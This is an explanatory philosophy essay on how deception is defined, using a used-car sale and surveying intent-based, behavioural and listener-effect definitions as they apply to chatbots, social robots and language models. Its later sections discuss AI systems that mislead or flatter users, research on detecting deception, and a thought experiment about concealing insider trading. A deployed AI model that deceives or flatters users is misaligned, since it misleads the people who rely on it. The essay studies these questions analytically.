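# Is deception in the speaker, the listener, or the interaction between them?

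## What does it mean to say that deception lies in the interaction?

Deception is, roughly, getting someone to believe something false. It depends on both the speaker (the party that sends a message, human or machine) and the listener (the party that receives it), because a speaker deceives nobody until a listener ends up with a false belief. Some writers therefore treat deception as something that happens between the two. Most people instead locate it in the speaker, since a con artist is deceptive whoever is listening. The idea that deception lies in the interaction can mean several things, and the sale of a used car can illustrate the differences.

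### A car, two buyers and a chatbot

Someone is selling a car with a gearbox that they know is failing and have never had repaired. When buyers ask about the car's history, the seller says, "It has never needed a garage." The seller would defend this as a report of the repair history. Read that way, it is true, since no garage has ever worked on the car, but only because the seller left the fault unrepaired.

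A mechanic hears the gearbox whine on the test drive, does not believe the car is sound, and leaves. A novice then takes the sentence to mean that nothing is wrong with the car and pays $2,000 more than it is worth.

Suppose instead that a dealer had advertised the same car on a website where a chatbot answers questions from service records. The clerk who filled in this car's record left out the gearbox. When the novice asks about the car's history, the chatbot produces the same sentence, and he draws the same conclusion and overpays by the same $2,000. The chatbot restates what the record contains, and nothing in it works towards giving him a false belief.

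The human seller is not far-fetched. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start and had twice gone to a mechanic. A buyer emails to ask whether the car has ever had problems. Participants in one group chose between admitting the breakdowns and replying, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before at -5 degrees Fahrenheit. In that group 71% chose the misleading truth. Participants in the other group chose between the same admission and a flat lie that the car had never had problems, and 55% lied, although the lie gave them an 80% chance of a sale and the misleading truth only 60%. The buyer was imaginary and a sale earned a bonus of one dollar, so these percentages are weak evidence about real car sales, but they do suggest that people find a misleading truth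 easier to live with than a lie. (Questions later arose about data in other papers by one co-author, Francesca Gino. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data for this paper, three of the other co-authors state that Gino did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.)

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The seller probably didn't lie to the novice. The philosopher Jennifer Saul's rough definitions in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021) fit the case well. A liar knowingly says something false, intending to deceive. A deliberately misleading speaker says something true, intending it to lead the audience into a false belief. Philosophers also call this second kind of statement a palter.

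Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, describes a common test for telling lying from misleading. The test is whether a speaker accused of lying can consistently deny having claimed the false thing. The seller can consistently say, "I never claimed the gearbox was fine. I only told you that no garage had ever worked on the car." If the seller had told the novice that nothing was wrong with the car, that defence would contradict the seller's own words. The defence doesn't answer the charge of trying to deceive. A strict listener could also reply that a car with a failing gearbox does need a garage, in which case the seller lied after all. The example assumes the narrower reading, that no garage had ever worked on the car.

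A second difference between the verbs matters more for the question of where deception lies. "Deceive" is what philosophers call a success verb. Like "persuade" or "cure", it implies a result, in this case a false belief, whereas "lie" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with Sophie, who falsely tells Nicole that she got no homework today. Nicole doesn't believe her, but Sophie has still lied. Similarly, if the seller had told the mechanic that the gearbox was perfect, the seller would have lied to her without deceiving her.

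It is also not enough for the listener to believe the lie. The same entry retells a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is false, but by bad luck it is true, and the guards find the man there. Ibbieta lied and the guards believed him, yet he did not deceive them about where his comrade was, because the belief he gave them was correct. In the car example, by contrast, the novice believes a true sentence and draws a false conclusion from it.

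Some philosophers separate lying from deceiving even further and hold that a lie needs no intention to deceive. In one of their examples, a student tells a dean that he didn't cheat, though he knows the dean already knows he did. Others reply that such a denial is not a lie.

Viebahn, following Saul, treats the verb "mislead" as another success term, and points out that people can mislead, but not lie, without meaning to. Lying is therefore more fairly compared with *attempting* to mislead. The adjective "misleading" applies to any message that tends to produce a false belief, whatever the speaker's aim and even if every word is true. The sentence about the garage is misleading whether it comes from the seller or the chatbot, even though it did not fool the mechanic. Attempting to deceive, by contrast, means sending a message in order to cause a false belief, whether or not anyone believes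 it. The seller did this with both buyers, while the chatbot had no such aim with either.

### Uptake and reliance

The novice supplied *uptake*, which the mechanic withheld. The term comes from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, where it has a narrower meaning. Austin distinguished three acts a person performs with an utterance. A locutionary act is uttering a sentence with a certain meaning. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying it, such as informing, warning or ordering. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as convincing or alarming someone. Even an illocutionary act needs something from the audience. The listener must understand the meaning of the words and their force, that is, whether they amount to a warning, an order or a plain statement. A speaker has not warned a crowd that did not hear the words or did not take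 them in the right sense. By "securing uptake," Austin meant securing this understanding.

In this narrow sense, the seller got uptake from the mechanic. She understood that the seller was telling her about the car's history and hoped to reassure her, but she didn't believe that the car was sound. Austin counted misleading among the perlocutionary acts, so his sense of uptake doesn't cover it. A discussion of deception needs a wider sense, in which uptake is whatever the listener does with a message: understanding it, believing it and drawing conclusions from it. The false belief that results is the most important part for deception.

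Austin also said that a judge who heard what was said should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts took place, but not which perlocutionary ones. Recordings of the seller's words to the mechanic and to the novice could be identical, so nobody could tell from the recordings alone which buyer the seller had deceived.

Using the wider sense, we can arrange the four exchanges in a grid. The rows depend on whether the speaker's aim is to cause a false belief. An aim here is what the speaker is trying to bring about in the listener's mind or conduct (for a machine, whatever plays that role).

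| | Uptake: the listener forms the false belief | No uptake: the listener does not form it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim present | Successful deception (seller and novice) | Failed attempt at deception (seller and mechanic) |
| Aim absent | Unintended misleading (chatbot and novice) | Misleading message that misleads nobody (chatbot and mechanic) |

Almost everyone would agree that the seller deceived the novice, but whether the chatbot's exchange with the novice was deceptive is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example involving two people. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi deceived Paul inadvertently. Many others follow the traditional definition, which limits "deceive" to intentional cases, and would say only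 that she misled him.

Uptake is a state of mind, but the novice lost his money by acting on it. *Reliance* means acting, or refraining from acting, because one believed a message. The novice relied on the sentence when he paid the extra $2,000. He also relied on it if he skipped an inspection that he would otherwise have booked. A listener can believe a message without relying on it. If the novice's bank had refused the loan, he would still have held the false belief but kept his money. A collector who wanted that model at any price might believe every word and overpay by the same $2,000, but not because of the belief. In court, a fraud claim usually requires reliance as well as a false belief.

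### Wrong, harm and fault

People who say that someone "was the victim of deception" often mean that somebody breached a duty (a wrong), that somebody suffered damage (a harm), and that somebody bears a share of the blame (fault). It helps to keep these three claims separate.

If sellers have a duty not to try to deceive buyers, then the seller wronged the mechanic, who lost nothing except perhaps half an hour. The chatbot's exchange with the novice did the same harm as the seller's. But if a disk error had wiped the gearbox from the record, and no reasonable check would have caught it, nobody might be to blame for that harm. In the original version, where the clerk forgot the entry, the blame may belong to the clerk or to a dealer who never checked the records, neither of whom communicated with the novice. A dealer who had guaranteed that its records were accurate would break that guarantee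 if they were wrong, and so wrong the buyer without being at fault, even after taking every possible care. Some people would blame the novice for buying a car without an inspection, although he owed the seller no duty to arrange one.

Economists similarly distinguish deception from its consequences. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, models a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who sees only the sender's message before making a decision. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is in the set Θ₀". Such a message is true if Θ₀ contains the true state θ and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth only if θ is the only state in Θ₀. On the seller's reading, "It has never needed a garage" describes every car that no garage has worked on, whether sound or neglected. The seller's car is in that set, so the message is true but far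 from the whole truth.

Sobel defines deception in terms of the receiver's beliefs. A message is deceptive if it leads the receiver to beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have (strictly, according to the sender's own model of how the receiver will react). The seller could have mentioned the gearbox, which would have brought the novice's beliefs closer to the truth. Damage is separate, and depends on whether the sender could have led the receiver to a better decision by acting differently. Under these definitions, no sender can deceive a receiver who ignores the message.

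### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that deception lies in the interaction can now be split into three.

The *definition claim* is that nothing counts as deception unless both speaker and listener meet certain conditions. One version requires the speaker to have an aim and the listener to have a false belief, so only the seller's exchange with the novice qualifies. AI researchers disagree about this. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception as an interactive process between a signaler and a receiver who forms a false belief, and does not require intention, whereas *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) counts an attempt to mislead someone with untrue information as deception.

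The *causal claim* is that features of the speaker and the listener together cause false beliefs and the harms that follow from them. It concerns how the novice came to lose $2,000, and whether it is true does not depend on what people call the episode.

The *fault claim* is that speaker and listener should share the blame for deception. It concerns what people owe each other and themselves.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. A person who accepts only the definition claim agrees that the seller did not deceive the mechanic, because she formed no false belief, but sees the novice's belief as a result of the deception, much as a death is the result of a killing. Every killing involves a death, but it doesn't follow that the victim helped to bring it about. On this view, ordinary trust is a background condition, the seller's sentence is the cause of the loss,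 and the seller is entirely to blame.

Someone else might accept only the causal claim, that the loss depended on both the seller and the buyer. Nobody would have overpaid if the buyer had been the mechanic instead of the novice, or if the seller had been frank. But this person may still use "deception" for what the seller tried to do to either buyer, whether or not it worked, and may blame only the seller. Similarly, a thief who tries every door in the street succeeds only at the unlocked one, but many people would blame only the thief.

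Accepting only the fault claim is possible but harder, because people usually blame someone for a loss only if their conduct made a difference to it. Suppose the novice was spending his family's savings and had promised them he would get the car inspected. Someone who thinks that omissions cause nothing could hold that the seller's sentence was the only cause of what happened, that the seller would have been guilty of deception even if the novice had dismissed it, and that the novice still deserves part of the blame because he broke his promise.

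People slide from one claim to another without noticing. TED's *Truth* page quotes the lie-detection expert Pamela Meyer: "Lying is a cooperative act." Taken literally, this is wrong, since Sophie didn't need Nicole's cooperation to lie. Meyer adds that a lie gets its power when someone else agrees to believe it, which is closer to the causal claim. But "agrees" suggests that the listener made a choice and bears some responsibility for it, and it's not obvious that the novice agreed to anything.

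*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) makes a more careful version of the same move. It describes deception by chatbots as "co-produced" by a model's training and the user's own projection, because users fill in the gaps in a fluent machine with their own social expectations. This causal claim is plausible. The paper also suggests that users may be complicit, and calls for models of "distributed responsibility". It concedes that this may sound harsh, but the aim is to help users, who may be able to withdraw from the process if they see their own part in it. Still, showing that users contribute to a deception is not enough to show that they are complicit in it. The novice's ignorance of gearboxes helped the seller's sentence mislead him, but whether he deserves any blame for that depends on what a buyer in his position ought to have known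 or checked.

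## Does deceiving someone require an aim to deceive?

The standard answer among philosophers is yes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying and deception, James Mahon gives what he calls the traditional definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Few philosophers in this debate would dispute that the listener must end up with a false belief, but they disagree about whether the deceiver must cause it intentionally. If intention is required, the dealer's chatbot did not deceive the novice.

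The philosopher Thomas Carson accepts two modified versions of the definition. In one, the deceiver doesn't have to think the belief is false, as long as he doesn't think it is true. Under this version, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no opinion about its safety, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. In the other, it is enough to cause someone to keep believing something false. Mahon himself has proposed that a deceiver must work by supplying evidence, so a surgeon who implants a belief in vampires by operating on someone's brain has not deceived the patient. All of these versions still require intention.

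### Teachers and honest mistakes

Suppose two teachers each tell a student that money in the stock market grows by 7% a year. Both know that actual returns vary and are sometimes negative. One wants to explain compound interest and plans to cover risk next week. The other earns a commission on an investment fund and hopes the student will invest before learning about the risk. Both students end up with the same false belief that growth is steady, but only the teacher on commission seems to have deceived anyone.

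The teachers differ in whether they need the student to be wrong. If the student had asked, "Is that just an average?", the honest teacher would have been pleased, and the lesson on compound interest would have gone just as well, but the teacher on commission might have lost the sale. So the honest teacher foresees a false belief without aiming at it. Kindness doesn't explain the difference, because people tell white lies out of kindness, and those lies still aim to deceive.

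If foreseeing a false belief were enough for deception, a speaker who knew the listener very well would deceive them with almost every sentence. Nearly any explanation leaves the listener wrong about something, and the better a speaker knows the listener, the more of these mistakes the speaker can predict.

Someone who rejects the aim requirement can reply that both teachers deceived the student but only one of them wronged him. The example doesn't refute this reply, but accepting it would mean that "deceive" covers a good deal of ordinary teaching and loses most of its force as an accusation.

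The other main argument for requiring an aim to deceive is that, without it, nobody could tell deception from honest error. Mahon criticises a dictionary definition of deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". By that standard, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. Steffi, from the example of the talk on "Lewis and the Christians", would also deceive Paul if she wrongly thought there was no philosophy talk on Friday and told him so.

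This argument is weaker than it seems. Steffi believed what she told Paul about Friday, so a definition could avoid counting her as a deceiver without mentioning aims, by requiring that the speaker not share the listener's false belief. That requirement doesn't exclude the original Lewis case, because Steffi never believed that the talk was about C. S. Lewis. Requiring that the speaker foresee the listener's mistake would exclude it, but would count the honest teacher as a deceiver. Only a requirement about aims gives the intuitive answer for both Steffi and the teacher. Misunderstandings and simplifications therefore support such a requirement better than honest errors do.

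### The case for unintended deception

Sissela Bok's book *Lying* (1978), however, gives modest support to the view that deception can be unintentional. It defines a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated". If all deception were intentional, the word "intentionally" would be redundant, so Bok seems to allow for messages that are deceptive without anyone meaning them to be. The support is only modest because the definition describes messages, and a message can be deceptive in the way that the sentence about the garage is misleading, by tending to produce a false belief. It doesn't follow that whoever sent it deceived anyone.

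Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go much further in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), distinguishing eight kinds of deception. A deceiver may cause a listener to gain a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief, or fail to gain a true one, or may let any of these happen. The following examples, most of them from Mahon's survey, illustrate the eight kinds.

| The listener... | The deceiver causes it | The deceiver lets it happen |
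|---|---|---|
| gains a false belief | The seller tells the novice about the car's history | You let a friend believe a news story that your boss resigned over ill health, when you know the company forced him out |
| keeps a false belief | You talk a friend out of doubts that would have led to the truth | You don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| loses a true belief | You distract a forgetful person so that a memory goes for good | You don't stop something else from distracting them |
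| fails to gain a true belief | You hide the newspaper page that reports an earthquake abroad | You don't mention the earthquake |

One objection to the bottom half of the table is that someone who never hears about the earthquake is ignorant, not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is likewise different from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

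All eight kinds of deception can be intentional, though. People who leave a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected usually do so on purpose, and anyone who hides a newspaper also acts on purpose. Someone could accept that people can deceive by omission or by letting a false belief stand, and still hold that deceiving requires an aim to deceive. One of the definitions in Mahon's survey covers all eight kinds and requires intention for each.

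Chisholm and Feehan separately allow that deception can be unintentional. The mechanic heard the gearbox whine, warned nobody and went home, so in a sense she let the next buyer form his false belief. If "letting" means only failing to prevent, then she deceived him, even though she never met him.

Their view fits some ordinary speech. People say that appearances deceive, and the novice might well complain that the website deceived him. Some writers on social robots also hold that a robot can deceive its users without anyone intending it. Carson and others would say "mislead" in these cases. The facts don't require either usage, but Carson's has the advantage of keeping separate words for what the seller did and what the clerk's forgotten entry did.

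### When the speaker is a machine

If deceiving requires an aim, it isn't obvious that an AI system can do it. Researchers disagree about whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, since there is no universally accepted theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes. A model's beliefs are also hard to identify in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that whether a model deceives strategically or by reflex depends on what it believes. But a change of context easily alters a language model's apparent beliefs, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

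Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, write that researchers can either weaken the definition of deception until it no longer mentions psychological states, or look for states in AI systems that function as beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* uses a weaker definition, which does not require intention. This definition draws on signaller and receiver accounts from biology, and adds that the outcome must be in line with the system's objectives.

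*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show the risk of judging by outputs alone. A program flips two coins. One determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." The program has no aim to deceive, even though this result looks like a deceiver's plan, because the coins are independent and nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on the user. Weighting the coins to produce this result more often would not give the program an aim.

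Whether a system has an aim is also a separate question from where the aim came from. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener using the scriptwriter's strategy. Shkolnikov defines deceit as requiring intent, but allows someone else to supply the objective.

### A definition in terms of behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the structure of Carson's looser version of the traditional definition, but defines belief and intention by behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram with chance variables (facts about the world), decision variables (what each agent chooses) and utility variables (what each agent gains). Arrows show which variables depend on which others and what each agent can observe. Each agent picks a policy, a rule for choosing given what it observes, to maximise its expected utility.

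In such a game, an agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knows that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known that the proposition was false. An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was its reason for choosing as it did. The test is whether it would have chosen differently if the effect were going to happen anyway. A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

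- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T gains 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and otherwise nothing. Suppose T's policy is to attack if and only if S retreats. S's gains are then as follows.

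| | S defends, so T does not attack | S retreats, so T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| S is strong | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| S is weak | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

S does better by defending, whatever its type. T therefore sees S defend every time and learns nothing about S's type, so the chance that S is strong is still 90%. T holds back because that earns it 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn it 0.1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

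In a round where S is weak, T doesn't attack. T would do the same if it knew that S was strong, but would attack if it knew that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T's decision, because if T were never going to attack, a weak S would retreat and gain 3 rather than defend and gain 2. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned this reasoning into a program that checks every possible state of a simple game for deception, and used it to train signallers that don't deceive.

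In this example, S's defending keeps T in a false belief by stopping T from finding out the truth. It doesn't make T any more confident, since T would have held back on the 90% odds alone.

The condition on S's own belief is even stranger. S can see that it is weak, yet in the behavioural sense it believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong, because it acts the same way in both cases. S therefore meets Carson's requirement that the deceiver not believe the falsehood, but not the traditional requirement that the deceiver believe it to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the definition to algorithms and adds the condition that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. Taken strictly, this condition would mean that the weak signaller does not deceive, because it would also have defended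 if it were strong.

The definition does answer the argument from honest error. In one of Ward and colleagues' cases, a tennis umpire with a 99% accurate view of the ball wrongly calls it in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call but also believes it, so there is no deception. In another, a submarine crew honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise in the signal gives another crew a false belief that the sender did not intend. These cases correspond to Steffi's mistake about Friday and her ambiguous remark about Lewis. The definition doesn't count the dealer's chatbot as deceptive either, because the chatbot would have repeated the service record whether or not the novice was going to buy.

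The conditions leave a gap because the intention they require concerns T's decision, not T's belief. Suppose the seller truthfully mentions that the car is red, hoping for a sale. The novice buys it because he thinks red cars hold their value better. The seller doesn't think so and never imagined that anyone did. Read literally, all three conditions hold: the seller spoke to get the sale, the novice acted on a false belief, and the seller did not share it. Yet the misunderstanding was as innocent as the one about Lewis.

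### A substitute for beliefs and desires

In the 2026 draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that typical behavioural definitions fail to separate deception from error. Suppose it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday's date, and she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He makes fun of her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary can't stand this, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday.

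Mary has passed on a mistake. But John's false belief also serves her goal of avoiding his mockery. Leonard Dung, a philosopher, has proposed a minimal definition on which something can deceive if its behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. If we used this as a definition of human deception, Mary would be a deceiver. Thormann makes the same complaint about Christian Tarsney's definition, which concerns a statement's effect on the listener's beliefs. (Neither was meant as a full definition of deception, as the draft acknowledges.)

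In the machine version of the example, a hypothetical language model tells a user that a seahorse emoji exists. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, doesn't contain one, but some people on internet forums claim that it does. The model has learned from those forums to represent the claim as true, much as it represents Paris as the capital of France. It links to a forum post as its source and convinces the user. Thormann's intuition is that the model has not strategically deceived anyone, even if convincing users earns it good ratings, because its answer matches what it represents as true.

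Thormann does not discuss Ward and colleagues, and these examples are not counterexamples to their definition. Mary hurries to the seminar and would not have done so had she known it was Monday. In their sense, she therefore believes that it is Tuesday, and she is innocent of deception for the same reason as the umpire. The argument from error works against definitions that leave out the speaker's beliefs, but not against every definition in terms of behaviour.

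A different argument in the draft does apply to Ward and colleagues: a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest speaker, in which case we need evidence about what is happening inside the system. They concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

Thormann's alternative relies on "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" (the "g" is for "generalized"), which are internal states defined by their function. A g-belief that p and a g-desire that q together cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. The two must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat just about qualifies, because it has separate states for the measured and target temperatures, and whether it turns on the heating depends on both. The states must also exist because they perform this function, whether through design, training or some other process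 of selection. G-beliefs can be false because a state can have a function and sometimes perform it badly.

A system then strategically deceives a listener about p if:

- its behaviour causes the listener to believe p, which is false, or prevents the listener from coming to believe that p is false;
- it g-believes that p is false;
- the behaviour results from a g-desire for this effect on the listener's beliefs, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will produce it.

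The seahorse model does not meet the condition on its own g-beliefs. The condition on g-desires fixes the problem shown by the red car example, because wanting the sale is no longer enough to count as deception. It also rules out reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead whenever it senses a predator, because the opossum is not adjusting its behaviour to what the predator thinks. Similarly, a language model may flatter users only because contradicting them led to bad ratings in training.

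It is less clear how Ward and colleagues would treat the flatterer. The finished model might flatter users whatever the effect, which suggests that it does not intend that effect. But training might have produced a different model if users had given good ratings whether or not they were flattered. The answer therefore depends on whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with its training.

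The definitions classify several of the human cases differently. The table uses Carson's looser version and treats Thormann's definition as if it applied to people, although, according to the draft, genuine beliefs and intentions matter more where they exist.

| Is it deception? | Traditional | Carson | Chisholm and Feehan | Ward and colleagues | Thormann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller tells the novice that the car has never needed a garage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
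| Michael, with no opinion on the bridge, vouches for it to get Gertrude across | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mary shows John the wrong date | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Steffi mentions the talk on Lewis | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The seller mentions that the car is red | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Michael's case matters most for AI. A chatbot is in his position if it assures a customer that a product is safe but has no internal state about whether it is. Under Thormann's definition, this would not be strategic deception, even if the chatbot was trying to convince the customer. Carson's version seems better here, since someone who tries to make others believe something without caring whether it is true can hardly claim to have made an honest mistake.

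It is also unclear whether current language models have the states that Thormann describes. Researchers can often tell whether a statement a model is processing is true by applying small classifiers, called probes, to the model's internal activity. When Yang and colleagues (2024), whom the draft cites, told models to lie but replaced some of their late-stage activity with activity from honest runs, the models answered honestly. Zhu and colleagues used probes to identify what a character in a story believed. But there is still no evidence that a model represents how *its own* answer will change a listener's beliefs, and that this representation helps to produce the answer. Thormann suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then interfering with it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

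## Can deception be defined by its effect on the listener alone?

Most of the definitions considered so far require something of the speaker, such as an intention or, for a machine, an internal state that functions like one. Some writers on robots and AI drop this requirement and define deception by its effect on the listener. If they are right, the dealer's chatbot deceived the novice just as the seller did, because both left him with the same false belief.

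### Robot seals and therapy dolls

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that it is easier to see that deception needs no intention if we look at the victim instead of the deceiver. Their main example is Paro, a furry robot baby harp seal that therapists use with older people, particularly those with dementia. It cries like a seal and responds to stroking and hitting (Sharkey and Wood, *The Paro seal robot*). Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, but they did not want anyone to think it was a living seal. Its looks and behaviour still give some users the impression that it can think or feel, which Sharkey and Sharkey call deception.

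Another of their examples is the ordinary baby doll. Manufacturers design these dolls as toys, but carers also give them to people with dementia to bring back memories of a rewarding time of life and to start conversations. Many come to believe the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are willing to give up their own bed so it can sleep well.

Sharkey and Sharkey also point to animals such as the viceroy butterfly, which birds can eat but avoid because its markings resemble those of a species they can't. The butterfly is a weaker example than the doll of deception by effect alone. Its markings spread because they kept birds away, so their misleading effect explains why they exist, which is close to the role an aim plays in a person. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires false beliefs to serve the deceiver's own goals, and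 the butterfly would qualify on a loose reading of "goals". But fooling people with dementia served no goal of the doll's manufacturer and played no part in shaping the doll, so if the doll deceives anyone, the effect alone must be enough.

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, take the opposite side. They are sceptical about applying a British principle of robot ethics that tells designers not to exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design. As Sharkey and Sharkey report their view, deception requires someone to intentionally create a false belief. On this view, using Paro involves no deception, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal.

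The two pairs also disagree about which false belief matters. Sorell and Draper look for the belief that the robot is a real animal or human, which few people form. Sharkey and Sharkey think it is enough that a patient believes Paro cares about her, even if she knows it is a machine. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* goes further and applies the term "partial deception" to people who know a machine is not alive but still hesitate to hurt it. This seems too broad, because someone who cries at a film has the same kind of reaction and needn't believe anything false.

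Even by Sorell and Draper's standard, some uses of Paro may be deceptive, because carers can intend to deceive even though the makers did not. *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception* describes a therapist who hands Paro to a restless patient and says, "Look who wanted to see you!" The patient asks whether it really wanted to see her, and the therapist says yes. Staff in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* likewise went along with residents who thought the robots were real animals, and cared more about the residents' wellbeing than about whether this was deception. The two pairs of authors still disagree about a patient who forms the same belief alone with the robot.

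They also disagree about when deception by robots is wrong. Sorell and Draper think it is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey would judge it by its likely impact on individuals and society. For example, a family might visit a grandmother less often because they think Paro is meeting her need for company. That would be a serious harm, but we can object to it without calling the robot deceptive, so the example doesn't help settle the definition of deception.

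Other writers also focus on the listener. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) count humanlike design as deception, intentional or not, once it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that the listener's expectations and experiences matter more than the deceiver's intentions, and that deception betrays only listeners who expected the truth. If buyers know that the traders in a market always greatly exaggerate what their rugs are worth, a trader who does so does not betray them.

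### Tarsney's definition

To judge a message by its effect on a listener's beliefs, we need a *reference belief* to compare them with. Sharkey and Sharkey use the truth: robots have no feelings, so anyone who thinks Paro is fond of them is wrong. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses something else. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further away from the beliefs that the listener would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". A listener is in these conditions if:

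- someone has presented the listener with all the available information that is relevant to the question;
- the listener has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because they are weaker than those philosophers often assume. The listener gets only public information, needn't reason well or draw the right conclusions from it, and has enough time but not unlimited time. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them with real people and see what those people believe.

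Tarsney gives three reasons for defining deception this way. One is that people can mislead without saying anything false, as the car seller did. A news channel can also do this by reporting one group's crimes endlessly without claiming that the group commits more than its share. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a narrower standard, under which AI systems should avoid statements they ought to have recognised as probably false. Users could then guard against subtler tricks by asking the AI, for example, whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Tarsney thinks this would help but not be enough, because people can't question an advert, and an unwary user may not think to ask.

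The second reason is that we can apply the definition without settling whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. An AI that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has them.

The third reason is Tarsney's argument against defining deception by objective truth. If a statement were deceptive only when it left people with beliefs that were false or went against the evidence, an AI could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to it. This would not count as deception, because they would end up with the well-supported belief that vaccines are generally safe. To separate this kind of paternalism from harmful deception, someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational, and in practice AI systems would end up promoting the beliefs of their developers or regulators. Such decisions are easier on uncontroversial questions,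 but Tarsney says paternalism is generally unnecessary there.

Tarsney's definition doesn't fully solve the vaccine problem, though. Suppose an anxious listener would panic on first reading about the side effects but would decide that the vaccine was safe after reading everything and thinking it over. Hiding the side effects moves this listener towards the belief they would endorse, so by this definition it is not deceptive about whether the vaccine is safe. The best reply is that the definition applies to one question at a time, and hiding the side effects is still deceptive about whether the vaccine has any. But anyone applying the definition then has to decide which questions matter.

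The word "endorse" also has to be read carefully. Tarsney explains it as endorsing a belief as rational or otherwise appropriate in the listener's *actual* circumstances. Suppose a coin landed heads and a newspaper printed the result, but the listener hasn't seen the paper and thinks the chance of heads is 50%. Her informed self might well say that 50% was a rational belief for someone who hadn't seen the paper. If that made 50% the reference belief, telling her the result would count as deceiving her. Tarsney can't intend this, because the definition borrows from ethical theories on which people ought to do what an idealised version of themselves would advise, and an informed adviser would tell her to believe the newspaper.

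### Measuring the distance

Suppose a buyer thinks a certain model of car has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If he read everything published about the model and took time to think, he would say 70%. An advert then persuades him that the chance is 95%. The advert moved his estimate in the right direction but too far. His estimate was 10 percentage points away from the one he would reach by reading and thinking, and is now 25 points away. If the advert tends to have this effect, it is deceptive under Tarsney's definition.

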